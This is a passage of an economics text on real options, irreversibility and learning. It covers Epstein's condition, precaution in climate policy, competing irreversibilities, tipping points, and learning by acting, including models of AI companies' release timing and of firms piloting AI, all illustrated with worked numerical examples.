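Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, tracked the yearly opening and closing decisions of 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997. They confirmed many of the real options model's predictions, including that a closed mine was less likely to reopen when gold prices were more volatile. But decisions to close a mine also depended on managerial factors specific to each firm, which the model leaves out.

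Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies the same methods to AI companies. In the model, a company privately observes the technical state of its product and can release either a cheap, reversible patch or a costly "pivot" that is harder to undo. It also decides how often to publish signals about performance and safety. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the company acts when conditions reach a threshold. Buhai predicts that companies will publish less often just before a major release, and that debt may distort the timing of pivots but not of patches. These predictions are theoretical, whereas the evidence on oil, land and gold comes from investors' actual decisions.

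## When future knowledge is a reason for less caution now

In the all-or-nothing version of the valley example, the prospect of learning can only favour waiting, because flooding the whole valley leaves nothing to decide later. But a government that chooses how much to flood, or how much to pollute, usually has decisions left to make whatever it does today. Future information then makes many of today's options more valuable, and the less cautious ones may gain the most.

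When the government could flood part of the valley, the value of learning fell from 4 with the valley intact to 2 with half of it flooded. The prospect of learning more was therefore a reason to flood less. If the value of learning instead rises with the size of today's action, the prospect of learning more is a reason to do more now.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, derived a general test. In the notation of Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, a planner chooses a today, receives some news about an unknown fact x, and then chooses b. The payoff is U(x, a, b). If the planner's beliefs after the news are p, the best the planner can then expect is

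j(a, p) = max over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b)

Let jₐ be the slope of j with respect to a, or how much the planner gains from slightly more of today's action. Epstein's condition concerns the curvature of this slope as beliefs change:

- If jₐ is convex in p, better information raises the best a or leaves it unchanged.
- If jₐ is concave in p, better information lowers the best a or leaves it unchanged.
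- If jₐ is neither, the direction depends on the particular news.

Curvature matters because more informative news spreads out the beliefs the planner may end up with. Someone who now puts the chance of a good outcome at 50% might expect to move to 40% or 60% after an imprecise survey, and to 10% or 90% after a precise one. The average is 50% in both cases. A convex function curves upward, so its average rises when its inputs spread out around the same average. If jₐ is convex, more informative news therefore makes an extra unit of today's action more valuable on average.

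In the partial-flooding example, jₐ is concave. If the good case has probability p, each flooded unit will be worth 18p − 8 on average in the second period. When this is positive, the government will flood the whole valley next period anyway, so having flooded a unit early makes no difference to second-period benefits. When it is negative, the government is stuck with the loss. The slope for a flooded share d is

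8 − 16d + min(18p − 8, 0)

The last term is concave in p, rising and then staying flat at zero. Without news, p stays at ½, the term is zero, and the government floods half the valley. With full news, p becomes 0 or 1, the term averages −4, and the government floods a quarter of it.

Epstein proved the same result for a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they pave now. This holds only if some of the possible news would lead the planner to pave more and some would make them regret what they had already paved.

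In both examples, today's choice limits tomorrow's but does not otherwise affect tomorrow's benefits. Freixas and Laffont studied this kind of problem in *On the Irreversibility Effect* (1984). Their theorem, as restated by Narain, Hanemann and Fisher in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), is that the irreversibility effect holds if the planner's objective is strictly quasi-concave, which here means it has a single peak.

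Freixas and Laffont also gave a counterexample, in which benefits in one of two possible cases rise and fall repeatedly as the level increases. An informed planner in that case has no need to go past the first peak. An uninformed planner has to pick one level for both cases and may want to go on to the second peak, because the other case rewards higher levels. Keeping high levels available is then worth more to the uninformed planner. Narain and colleagues changed the example so that the effect held even though benefits had more than one peak, which shows that having a single peak is sufficient but not necessary. They add that most plausible benefit functions have a single peak, so this exception has little practical importance.

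### Pollution that accumulates

Accumulating pollution is a more serious exception, because today's emissions add to later damage. Suppose a country emits a now and b later, with benefits of 12a − a²/2 and 12b − b²/2. The damage, x(a + b)²/2, depends on total emissions. The severity x is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the country may learn its value before choosing b.

| | No news expected | News expected |
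|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 4 | 6 |
| Later emissions if harmless | 4 | 12 |
| Later emissions if harmful | 4 | 0 |

The country emits more now if it expects to learn how harmful emissions are, because it will cut them sharply if they prove harmful. Those cuts keep the total low, which limits the harm from each earlier unit. When the country has emitted 4, one more unit adds 8 to expected damage if it will not learn, but only about 5.3 if it will. The value of learning rises with early emissions, from 12 if the country emits nothing now to 27 if it emits 6.

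The example does not justify ignoring the damage. A country that ignored it would emit 12 now, twice as much as the country that expects news.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) challenged economists' argument that the irreversibility effect called for stronger climate policy. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, because two effects bend the slope in opposite directions. As long as later emissions are positive, the country can offset early emissions by cutting later ones. Once later emissions reach zero, each extra early unit stays in the total. In the table, the country that learns of harm is exactly at this limit.

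Ulph and Ulph derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect does hold. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information about damage was a reason to cut emissions less today.

The effect of learning on early emissions depends on the shapes of the benefit and damage functions. Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises early emissions when both functions are quadratic, as in the example. With suitably chosen logarithmic functions, learning has no effect on early emissions, and with suitably chosen square-root functions, it lowers them.

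### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether better future science could justify more prevention today even if no hard constraint ever mattered. In their model, society consumes a product that may prove toxic. Second-period consumption is

c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of the product consumed in each period, x is the damage per unit, and δ is the share of early consumption that remains toxic.

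The answer depends on two features of the utility function v, which measures the satisfaction that society gets from second-period consumption:

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a small gamble. It is high when the value of an extra unit falls quickly as consumption rises.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone saves more when future income becomes riskier.

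Gollier and colleagues proved that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better information reduces consumption today if P is greater than 2A and increases it if P is less than 2A. They explain this by two opposing forces. Better information lets society consume more on average in the future, so it worries less and consumes more now. But society will also take larger risks if the news is good, which makes future consumption more variable, and a prudent society prepares for this by consuming less now. They call this second force the precautionary effect, a term also used for the overall response to learning when no constraint matters.

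Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, under which people feel the same about gambling a given percentage of their consumption however much they consume. If the coefficient is γ and consumption is c, then absolute risk aversion, A, is γ/c and absolute prudence, P, is (γ + 1)/c. P is greater than 2A only if γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, which means γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues state the same threshold.

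For example, suppose society will have 100 to consume in the second period apart from the product. Each unit used in either period causes damage of 2 if the product is toxic and none if it is harmless. A unit used in the second period therefore yields a net gain of 1 if the product is harmless and a net loss of 1 if it is toxic. The product has a 75% chance of being harmless, and research would raise this to 90% or lower it to 60% with equal probability.

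The table shows how much society would use in the second period if it used almost nothing today. The cost columns give the expected damage, in utility, from the first unit used today. A utility of 1 is the value of an extra unit when consumption is 100.

| γ | Later use, no news | Later use, good or bad news | Cost, no news | Cost, news expected | Effect of news on use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
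| 0.5 | 80 | 98 or 38 | 1.12 | 1.15 | Lower |
| 1 | 50 | 80 or 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 2 | 27 | 50 or 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 | Higher |

At γ = 0.5, society uses 98 units after good news. If the product proves toxic after all, only 2 units are left, and further damage from today's use greatly reduces welfare. At γ = 2, society takes smaller risks and always has at least 50 units left. The average gain from better decisions outweighs the extra variability, so today's use becomes less harmful to welfare.

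According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. In this model, if γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason for less prevention today, unless a constraint changes the result. Many climate models use logarithmic utility, where γ is 1. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why studies using those models found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy.

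The rule holds for all risks only if the utility function belongs to a family that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. For any other utility function, better information lowers today's consumption in some cases and raises it in others.

### Preferences and constraints

The precautionary effect comes from preferences and can occur even when people can reverse today's choice. The irreversibility effect comes from the constraint that c₂ cannot be negative, because in this model nobody can remove the product already consumed. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for the risks and utility functions their results cover, both effects favour consuming less today if P is at least 2A.

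They simulated the two effects at three values of γ. At γ = 0.5, the most informative research they considered cut today's consumption from 10 to less than 2 with the constraint, and by a smaller amount without it. At γ = 1, better information affected today's consumption only when it was good enough for the constraint to bind. At γ = 2, the effects opposed each other, so some improvements in information slightly reduced today's consumption while others increased it.

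Constraints can also favour less prevention, for example when the cost of pollution-control equipment is sunk.

Reversing a decision is often costly rather than impossible, which further weakens the general rule. Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule" after replacing the hard constraint in several standard models with a cost that rises smoothly as people try to change course. In a version of Arrow and Fisher's problem about developing wild land, the direction of the effect depended on how the curvature of this cost changed, which an analyst would rarely know.

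### What remains of the precautionary principle

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is one of several versions of the precautionary principle. Gollier and colleagues interpret the principle to mean that a society expecting better science should do at least as much prevention now as one that expects none. This is not true in general. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, likewise conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for raising or cutting emissions today.

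A weaker version of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, still holds. In the emissions example, the country that expects to learn more still emits only half as much as one that ignores the damage. In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart rejects strong versions of the principle as unsound, but he still wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of more information before they allow risky activities.

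Economists sympathetic to the precautionary principle reply that learning is only part of the case for early action. Gollier (2001), in *Precautionary principle*, gives two other reasons to do more now, which are that poorly understood risks are hard to insure and that nobody knows how well off future generations will be. Gollier and Treich, in a reference entry also titled *Precautionary principle*, add that people may dislike risks whose probabilities they don't know. These arguments can justify precaution in particular cases, but Gollier concludes that the principle is sometimes a bad guide and cannot replace a careful cost-benefit analysis.

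Narain and colleagues defend the irreversibility effect by arguing that the conditions of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even when γ is above 1. This is right for some particular pieces of news. But Epstein showed that when the slope is neither convex nor concave, some changes in information raise today's action and others lower it, so a regulator would still need to study the case at hand.

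Narain and colleagues also dispute the role of risk aversion. In Epstein's model, a person saves while waiting to learn the return on later savings. Saving keeps options open, but the prospect of information increases saving only if risk aversion, γ, is below 1. The same γ also determines how willing the person is to shift consumption between periods, so Narain and colleagues simulated preferences that separate the two. Learning reduced saving only when people were reluctant to shift consumption over time, whether their risk aversion was high or low. They consider this a special case, because standard project appraisal simply adds up discounted benefits.

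However, standard models cannot in general separate the two traits while also keeping people consistent over time and indifferent to when they learn the outcome of a risk (Kubler, Selden and Wei 2026, *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*). Some of the simulated response to learning may therefore reflect a preference for finding out the outcome early or late.

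The emissions example is also hard to dismiss as a special case of this kind. Its planner is risk-neutral and simply adds up benefits and damages over the two periods, yet still emits more today when better information is coming.

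## When both acting and waiting are irreversible

In the valley example, a government that waits gives up one period's income and keeps every other possibility open. Other delays do permanent harm. Postponing cuts in greenhouse gas emissions adds gases that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But cutting emissions early is also hard to undo, because a government can't recover the money spent on rebuilding power stations if climate change proves mild. A decision involves competing irreversibilities when acting and waiting both have effects that nobody can undo.

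### A precaution that costs more later

Suppose a precaution costs 3 now or 5 next period and prevents all the damage whenever it is taken. Without it, the damage will be 0 or 8, with equal probability. A government that will learn nothing more should pay 3 now, because doing nothing has an expected cost of 4 and paying later costs 5. If the government will learn next period whether the damage will be 0 or 8, it should wait. It then pays 5 only if the damage will be 8, for an expected cost of 2.5 rather than 3.

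This result depends on the late precaution still working. If repair is impossible by then, waiting has an expected cost of 4, and the government should pay 3 now. The result also depends on the early spending being unrecoverable. If the government could resell its equipment for 2 on learning that there was no threat, acting now would cost 2 on average, which is less than 2.5.

| Version of the example | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
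|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 3 | 2.5 | Wait |
| No news arrives | 3 | 4 | Act now |
| Later repair is impossible | 3 | 4 | Act now |
| Equipment can be resold for 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Act now |

With everything else as in the base example, acting now is better if the late precaution costs more than 6, or if the government can recover more than 1 of its early spending. So the choice depends on whether the early spending or the harm from waiting is harder to undo.

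### Lasting gases and sunk equipment

In climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Waiting allows more emissions, and Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain in the atmosphere for several thousand years. The rest will decay over centuries. Acting can mean investing in renewables, nuclear power and carbon capture, and the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science body, described such investments as "essentially irreversible" from an economic point of view. Waiting can also involve sunk costs if companies build more coal-fired power stations in the meantime.

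Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that an ordinary cost-benefit test leaves out two opposing effects of irreversibility. A policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait, so ignoring this effect makes the test too favourable to acting now. The permanent damage that a policy prevents is a "sunk benefit" and a reason to act sooner, so ignoring it biases the test towards waiting.

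A society that expects to learn more might emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or spend less on pollution control to avoid wasting money. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studied this tension, which Kolstad had already examined in a 1992 model where pollution never decays. According to Pindyck, faster learning lowered initial emissions in that model if none of the control cost was sunk. If some of it was sunk, faster learning could raise or lower them, and the 1996 model gave the same general result. In related work, Kolstad found that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones.

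### How large the two effects are

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example of both effects. A policy with a sunk cost of $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays at 2% a year, and the interest rate is 4%. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, this figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so it passes the ordinary test by $0.5 billion.

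The alternative is to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage rises to $30. Acting now means paying $2 billion for certain, instead of an even chance of paying it in ten years, which is worth $0.67 billion today. The extra cost of acting now is therefore $1.33 billion. In return, society avoids two kinds of damage:

- $0.824 billion from pollution that would accumulate during the ten years of waiting
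- $0.419 billion from later pollution, which would continue if the damage proved low and the government never acted

These benefits total $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. Acting now would be better if the pollution decayed more slowly, or if most of the policy's cost were recoverable.

| Version of Pindyck's example | Extra cost of acting now ($ billion) | Extra benefit of acting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
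|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| 90% of the policy's cost is recoverable | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

In the third row, the government would cancel the policy after ten years if the damage proved low. Acting now is better if it can then recover more than about 75% of the cost.

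The last row keeps the average damage at $20 but makes it more uncertain, which strengthens the case for waiting. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because, for a given average, the value of waiting depends only on how low the damage might turn out to be. The high figure still matters if it raises the average. If the damage could be either $10 or $50, acting now would be better than waiting by about $0.2 billion, because pollution emitted during the delay would keep causing damage afterwards.

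Pindyck also let the government choose how much pollution to cut, with each additional ton costing more than the last. In one version, waiting was better by $68 million, but acting now was better by $76 million when each ton cost $3,000 less to eliminate permanently. Cheaper cuts put less money at risk and make it worth preventing more pollution immediately.

In Pindyck's 1998 model, the government can act at any time, and the damage per ton follows the same kind of random path as the value of a project in McDonald and Siegel's investment model. With the same costs and a 2% decay rate, the policy passes the ordinary test once the damage reaches $16 a ton per year. At a volatility of 20%, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32, and at 40%, until it reaches about $60.

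In this model, slower decay makes each ton more harmful, but at 20% volatility the government should still wait until damage reaches twice the ordinary threshold. If the pollution never decayed, the ordinary threshold would be about $11 and the correct one about $21, so the government should still wait at the current damage of $20. The rule stays the same because damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, so a ton emitted today does the same harm whatever society emits later. Permanent pollution raises the cost of delay but doesn't create a separate option worth preserving.

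*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later gave a complete proof of this solution, but showed that the one for damage that rises with the square of the pollution stock was wrong. Pindyck thinks damage from most pollutants probably rises more than proportionally with the stock, so the doubling rule is a weak guide to real climate policy.

### Why models disagree about which effect is stronger

*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) compared the two effects in a two-period model with learning between the periods. Sunk equipment reduced the best level of investment in the first period, and long-lasting gases increased it. Investment was also higher when the risk of damage depended on the amount of gas in the atmosphere.

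In Fisher and Narain's 2002 draft, sunk equipment had by far the largest effect. First-period investment fell from about $30 billion to zero as the equipment went from fully convertible to fully sunk, while varying the decay rate of the gases changed investment by less than $1.5 billion. They explain that greenhouse gas concentrations change little over the first period, whatever the decay rate.

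The same two economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. Their 1999 model covered the long run, when investment only replaces worn-out equipment, and didn't allow anyone to act on new information. In a revised version, *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (2000), Narain and Fisher found that making the pollutant longer-lasting increased long-run investment. Making equipment harder to convert had no effect, because a society that will always need the equipment has no reason to want its money back.

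Narain and Fisher call equipment sunk if society cannot convert it to another use, whereas Kolstad calls it sunk if it wears out slowly. They object to Kolstad's definition because durable equipment may still be cheap to convert, but report that their own results do not hold under alternative definitions.

The 2003 result is more relevant to a government deciding what to do this decade. Narain and Fisher acknowledge that the main questions about greenhouse gases are how soon and how strictly to control them, and that the long-run state may be far away. But a two-period model may understate the effect of gases that last for centuries.

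### Tipping points

Gradual damage gives a government time to respond, but a system can also pass a tipping point, a level of change beyond which it shifts into a different state. The system may not shift back when the original pressure is removed. For example, if the Amazon rainforest became savannah, it could not return to rainforest for several centuries even if temperatures fell to today's level, according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023).

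Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, noted that sunk costs often have a stronger effect on policy than irreversible damage does. They re-examined this for damage that begins at an unknown tipping point, using a biological invasion as their example. They considered two ways in which a system might tip:

- **A critical threshold.** The system tips when damage reaches a certain level, but nobody knows the level in advance.
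- **A random event.** The system can tip at any time, with a probability known as the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The difference matters to a government that wants to wait. If the threshold is fixed and the system responds immediately, holding pollution at a level that has already proved safe adds no danger. With a constant hazard, the danger continues even if pollution stops rising. *Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) makes the same point about fish stocks and other renewable resources, showing that a stock with a positive hazard will eventually tip even if it stays constant. Narain and Fisher chose a hazard for their own model because the effects of pollution lag behind its build-up, so a level that seems safe today may not be.

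The precaution example shows how much such a danger can matter. Suppose there is a chance h that, if the threat is real, it will be too late for the precaution when the news arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then

½[5(1 − h) + 8h] = 2.5 + 1.5h

This is more than 3 if h is above one-third. If the possible damage were 80 instead of 8, acting now would be better whenever h was above about 1.3%. The size of the damage doesn't affect the cost of waiting when late precaution is certain to work, but when it might fail, a very large loss can justify early action even if failure is unlikely.

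Sims and Finnoff suggest that environmental disputes may persist partly because people disagree about how irreversible the damage is and define precaution differently. Two people who put h at 10% and 50% would disagree about the base version of this example even if they agreed on every cost. The speed of the process also matters. *When is a "wait and see" approach to invasive species justified?* (2013) concluded that governments can sensibly postpone action against species that spread slowly and fairly predictably.

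It is difficult to assign any probability to many climate tipping points, as Titton (2026) emphasises in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*. An analyst can still calculate the value of h at which the decision changes, then ask whether the true value could plausibly be higher.

### What climate models recommend today

Several numerical models support strong early action. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner treat emissions as a financial risk and calculate the best price to charge for them. In one version, they set the expected damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide at about $40, with only a small addition for risk. Delaying the best carbon price by 15 years in that version does as much harm as losing 6% of consumption. In a later version, EZ-Climate, the best price is high today and is expected to fall as people learn how serious the damage is.

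This differs from the usual advice to start with a low carbon price and raise it over time. It resembles the version of Pindyck's example in which most of the cost is recoverable, since a government can lower the price if the news is good. But the investments the price causes are harder to reverse. A company that has built a wind farm cannot recover its costs if the price falls.

*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) also modelled carbon pricing under risk and found economic support for the warming targets of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Lemoine and Traeger (2011) added irreversible tipping points to a relative of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. The tipping point lies at an unknown temperature, so emissions policy affects both the probability and the timing of crossing it. In terms of the precaution example, the government can reduce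 h by cutting emissions while it waits for news.

A high carbon price today may reflect large expected damage or a strong dislike of risk, so it doesn't show that the prospect of learning favours early action. It is compatible with Ulph and Ulph's finding that learning was usually a reason to cut emissions less today.

### Comparing the two commitments

The precaution example can be turned into a test for other decisions. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and D the damage it would do. Acting now costs A, of which the government can recover R if the threat proves unreal. Acting later costs L, and h is again the chance that it will be too late. The government should wait if

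p[(1 − h)L + hD] < A − (1 − p)R

To use this rule, an analyst has to list the options each choice rules out, then estimate the cost of reversing that choice and when the news will arrive. Later news is likely to raise both L and h because the damage has longer to build up.

Narain and Fisher mention a decision about nuclear waste that shows how the test works. A government can build an underground repository now or leave the waste at power plants, where people nearby receive low doses of radiation. Nobody is certain whether such doses cause illness over many years.

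| | Build the repository now | Leave the waste at the plants |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice forecloses | Other uses of the money | Preventing exposure in the meantime |
| Cost of reversal | Most construction costs are lost | Moving the waste later stops further exposure but cannot undo past doses |
| Useful news | Evidence that low doses are harmless | Evidence that low doses are harmful |

If health studies could settle the question in five years, the government might reasonably wait, since few people would receive a large total dose by then. If the studies would take forty years, many residents would already have received most of their lifetime exposure, and a repository built then could not help them.

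## When information arrives only by acting

In the dam example, information about the valley arrives over time whether or not anyone builds the dam. Economists call this learning by waiting. With learning by acting, information arrives only if someone takes at least part of the action. However long an oil company waits, it may not know whether a field holds enough oil to sell until it drills a well.

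### A trial in the valley

Suppose the government can learn what the flooded valley will be worth only by flooding part of it. Waiting is then worth 1, as in the earlier version where no news arrives, and flooding everything now is still worth 3.

Now suppose that flooding a tenth of the valley is enough to reveal the outcome, and that income and losses are proportional to the area flooded. The government earns 0.2 in the first period. If the news is good, it floods the rest and collects 10. If the news is bad, it stops and loses 0.8 on the part already under water. The trial is worth

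0.2 + ½(10) + ½(−0.8) = 4.8.

A trial on a share d of the valley is worth 5 − 2d, so the government should run the smallest trial that gives an answer.

| Version of the example | Wait | Flood everything | Flood a tenth | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial reveals the outcome | 1 | 3 | 4.8 | Trial |
| The trial reveals nothing | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | Flood everything |
| In the bad case, the trial ruins the whole valley | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | Flood everything |
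| The news would arrive anyway | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | Wait |

The trial is better than flooding everything if it has more than a 50% chance of revealing the outcome.

Containing the harm becomes more important as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 80 instead of 8, a government without news would never flood the valley, and waiting would be worth 0. A contained trial would be worth 1.2. But the government should not run the trial if, in the bad case, it would have more than about a 3.3% chance of ruining the whole valley.

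### The dispute over learning by developing

In 1984, Freeman and, separately, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion changes if only development produces information. They argued that a planner should then develop at least a small part of the land now. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything, in which case the planner should develop either all of the land or as little as possible.

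Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic, writing that it "surely requires no algebra", but doubted that it applied to most environmental disputes. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy, and research can resolve that without anyone clearing the land, as Fisher and Krutilla had argued for wild plants. Such research costs money and needs planning, but the decision to do it is separate from the decision to develop. Disagreements about advanced AI are also partly about whether people can learn about its dangers by waiting or only by building it.

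Even if only development produces information, the right amount of development depends on how much each additional unit reveals. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assumed that the chance of learning rises with the area developed. Felling a few trees, for example, reveals little about whether logging would wipe out a species. If the chance of learning the valley's value equals the share flooded, the government should flood three-quarters of it, which is worth 3.25, only slightly more than the 3 from flooding everything. If preservation already looks better on average, it can be right to develop nothing and give up the information.

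Attanasi and Montesano also allowed news to arrive in both ways, and separated the waiting value from the testing value. The waiting value is the gain from news that may arrive with time, and the testing value is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing. In the next table, each tenth of the valley that the government floods adds 4 percentage points to the chance of learning the outcome.

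| Chance of news without a trial | Waiting value | Share flooded now if trials teach nothing | Share flooded now if trials can teach | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.025 |
| 40% | 0 | 100% | 62.5% | 0.225 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0% | 37.5% | 0.225 |

Learning by acting can therefore protect land. In the first two rows, a government that could learn nothing from a trial would flood the whole valley at once. The chance to test gives it a reason to keep some of the valley intact until it knows more. But in the last row, the chance to test leads the government to flood land it would otherwise have left alone.

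In the valley, testing value rises with the chance that news will arrive by itself until that chance reaches 50%, then falls. It peaks at 0.4, where the government would otherwise be indifferent between flooding and waiting. Attanasi and Montesano conclude that testing value always rises with this chance, but their own formulas do not support that.

### Investment in stages

Companies often learn by acting when they pay for a project in stages and can stop after any stage. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects that pay nothing until the last stage is complete. Each stage costs money and reveals more about the final benefit. If the prospects become poor enough, the company abandons the project and loses only what it has already spent.

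Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ its expected benefit and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, a measure of how uncertain it is. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that the benefit follows a bell curve and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The company should then continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all values of Y that are at least μ. If the remaining cost is 100 and there is almost no uncertainty, the company needs an expected benefit of about 100 to continue. With a standard deviation of 50, it needs only 79, and with a standard deviation of 100, only 30. Once the standard deviation is above about 125, the company should continue even if the expected benefit is zero.

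More uncertainty lowers the threshold for investing in the next stage because the company can pay for that stage alone and continue only if the results are good enough. The same reasoning can justify a cheap seismic test of an oil field that looks unprofitable on average, because the test may show that this field is better than average.

The exact figures depend on how quickly uncertainty falls, and Roberts and Weitzman admit that little is known about this for most research projects. They chose their assumption partly because it gives a simple rule.

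The cost of a project can also be uncertain. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished two reasons for this:

- **Technical uncertainty** is about how much time, effort and material a project will need. A company can resolve it only by doing the work.
- **Input cost uncertainty** is about things outside the project, such as wages, the price of materials and government regulations. These change whether or not the company is building.

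In his example of technical uncertainty, a company pays 1 for the first phase of a project that will yield 2.8 when finished. The first phase has an even chance of finishing the project; otherwise, a second phase costing 4 is needed. The expected cost of finishing is 3, so the project fails the ordinary test by 0.2. But the company can abandon the project if it needs the second phase, so starting is worth −1 + ½(2.8) = 0.4. The company gains nothing by waiting, because it can only find out whether the second phase is needed by starting.

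His example of input cost uncertainty has the opposite result. A project will yield 3.2 and costs 3 today, but next period the cost will fall to 2 or rise to 4, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 0.2. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, is worth ½(3.2 − 2) = 0.6.

Many projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. A company building a nuclear power station in the 1980s could learn how difficult the engineering was only by building, but new regulations could raise its costs even while construction was halted. Companies can also resolve some technical uncertainty by commissioning an engineering study without committing to build, though Pindyck leaves this out of his model.

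### Long construction times

Uncertainty can also encourage an early start when a project takes years to build, as Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996. Suppose a company can pay 3 this year to start a plant and 3 next year to finish it, just in time for a single year of sales. If sales are certain to be worth 6, the project breaks even. If sales are equally likely to be worth 11 or 1, and the company learns which before paying the second 3, it finishes the plant only in the good case. Starting is then worth −3 + ½(11 − 3) = 1. A company that waits to learn the value of sales before starting will miss them.

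This effect has limits. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when construction is quick. When construction is slow enough, a little uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013) report in *Implementation lag and the investment decision* that the usual results are overturned if the project is sufficiently reversible or its value grows fast enough. In the example, the company can reverse course by not making the second payment.

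The effect may also be small. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand. When a power station took one year to build, more uncertainty delayed investment, as in the standard theory. When it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and with plausible figures it made the company build slightly earlier and choose a smaller plant.

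### Pilots of AI in companies

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding when to adopt AI. In this model, a company can deploy AI throughout a business process now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but its cost is sunk and the installed system benefits from only part of the later progress in AI. A company that runs a pilot or waits can decide next period, when it knows how good AI has become. The pilot also builds skills that make later deployment more profitable.

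| Expected future capability (today = 1) | Share of later progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the first row, the pilot costs 0.12, but it would beat waiting at any cost below about 0.22. Full deployment becomes the best choice once the installed system captures more than about 48% of later progress. If expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, that threshold rises to about 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to postpone full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. Greater uncertainty about future capability has a similar effect, because it makes both piloting and waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now.

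Unlike the trial in the valley, Tewari's pilot adds a known amount of skill and resolves no uncertainty. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but no lasting skill would be worth less than waiting. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies, and the main model leaves out competitors and the cost of making a system easy to upgrade. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI.

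### Waiting for someone else's experiment

If others can see the results of an experiment, each may prefer to let someone else run it. Suppose several governments own similar valleys, and one trial would settle the question for all of them. Monitoring the trial costs 1.5, so running it is worth 3.3 instead of 4.8. A government that watches another's trial gets 5. If nobody runs one, waiting is worth 1.

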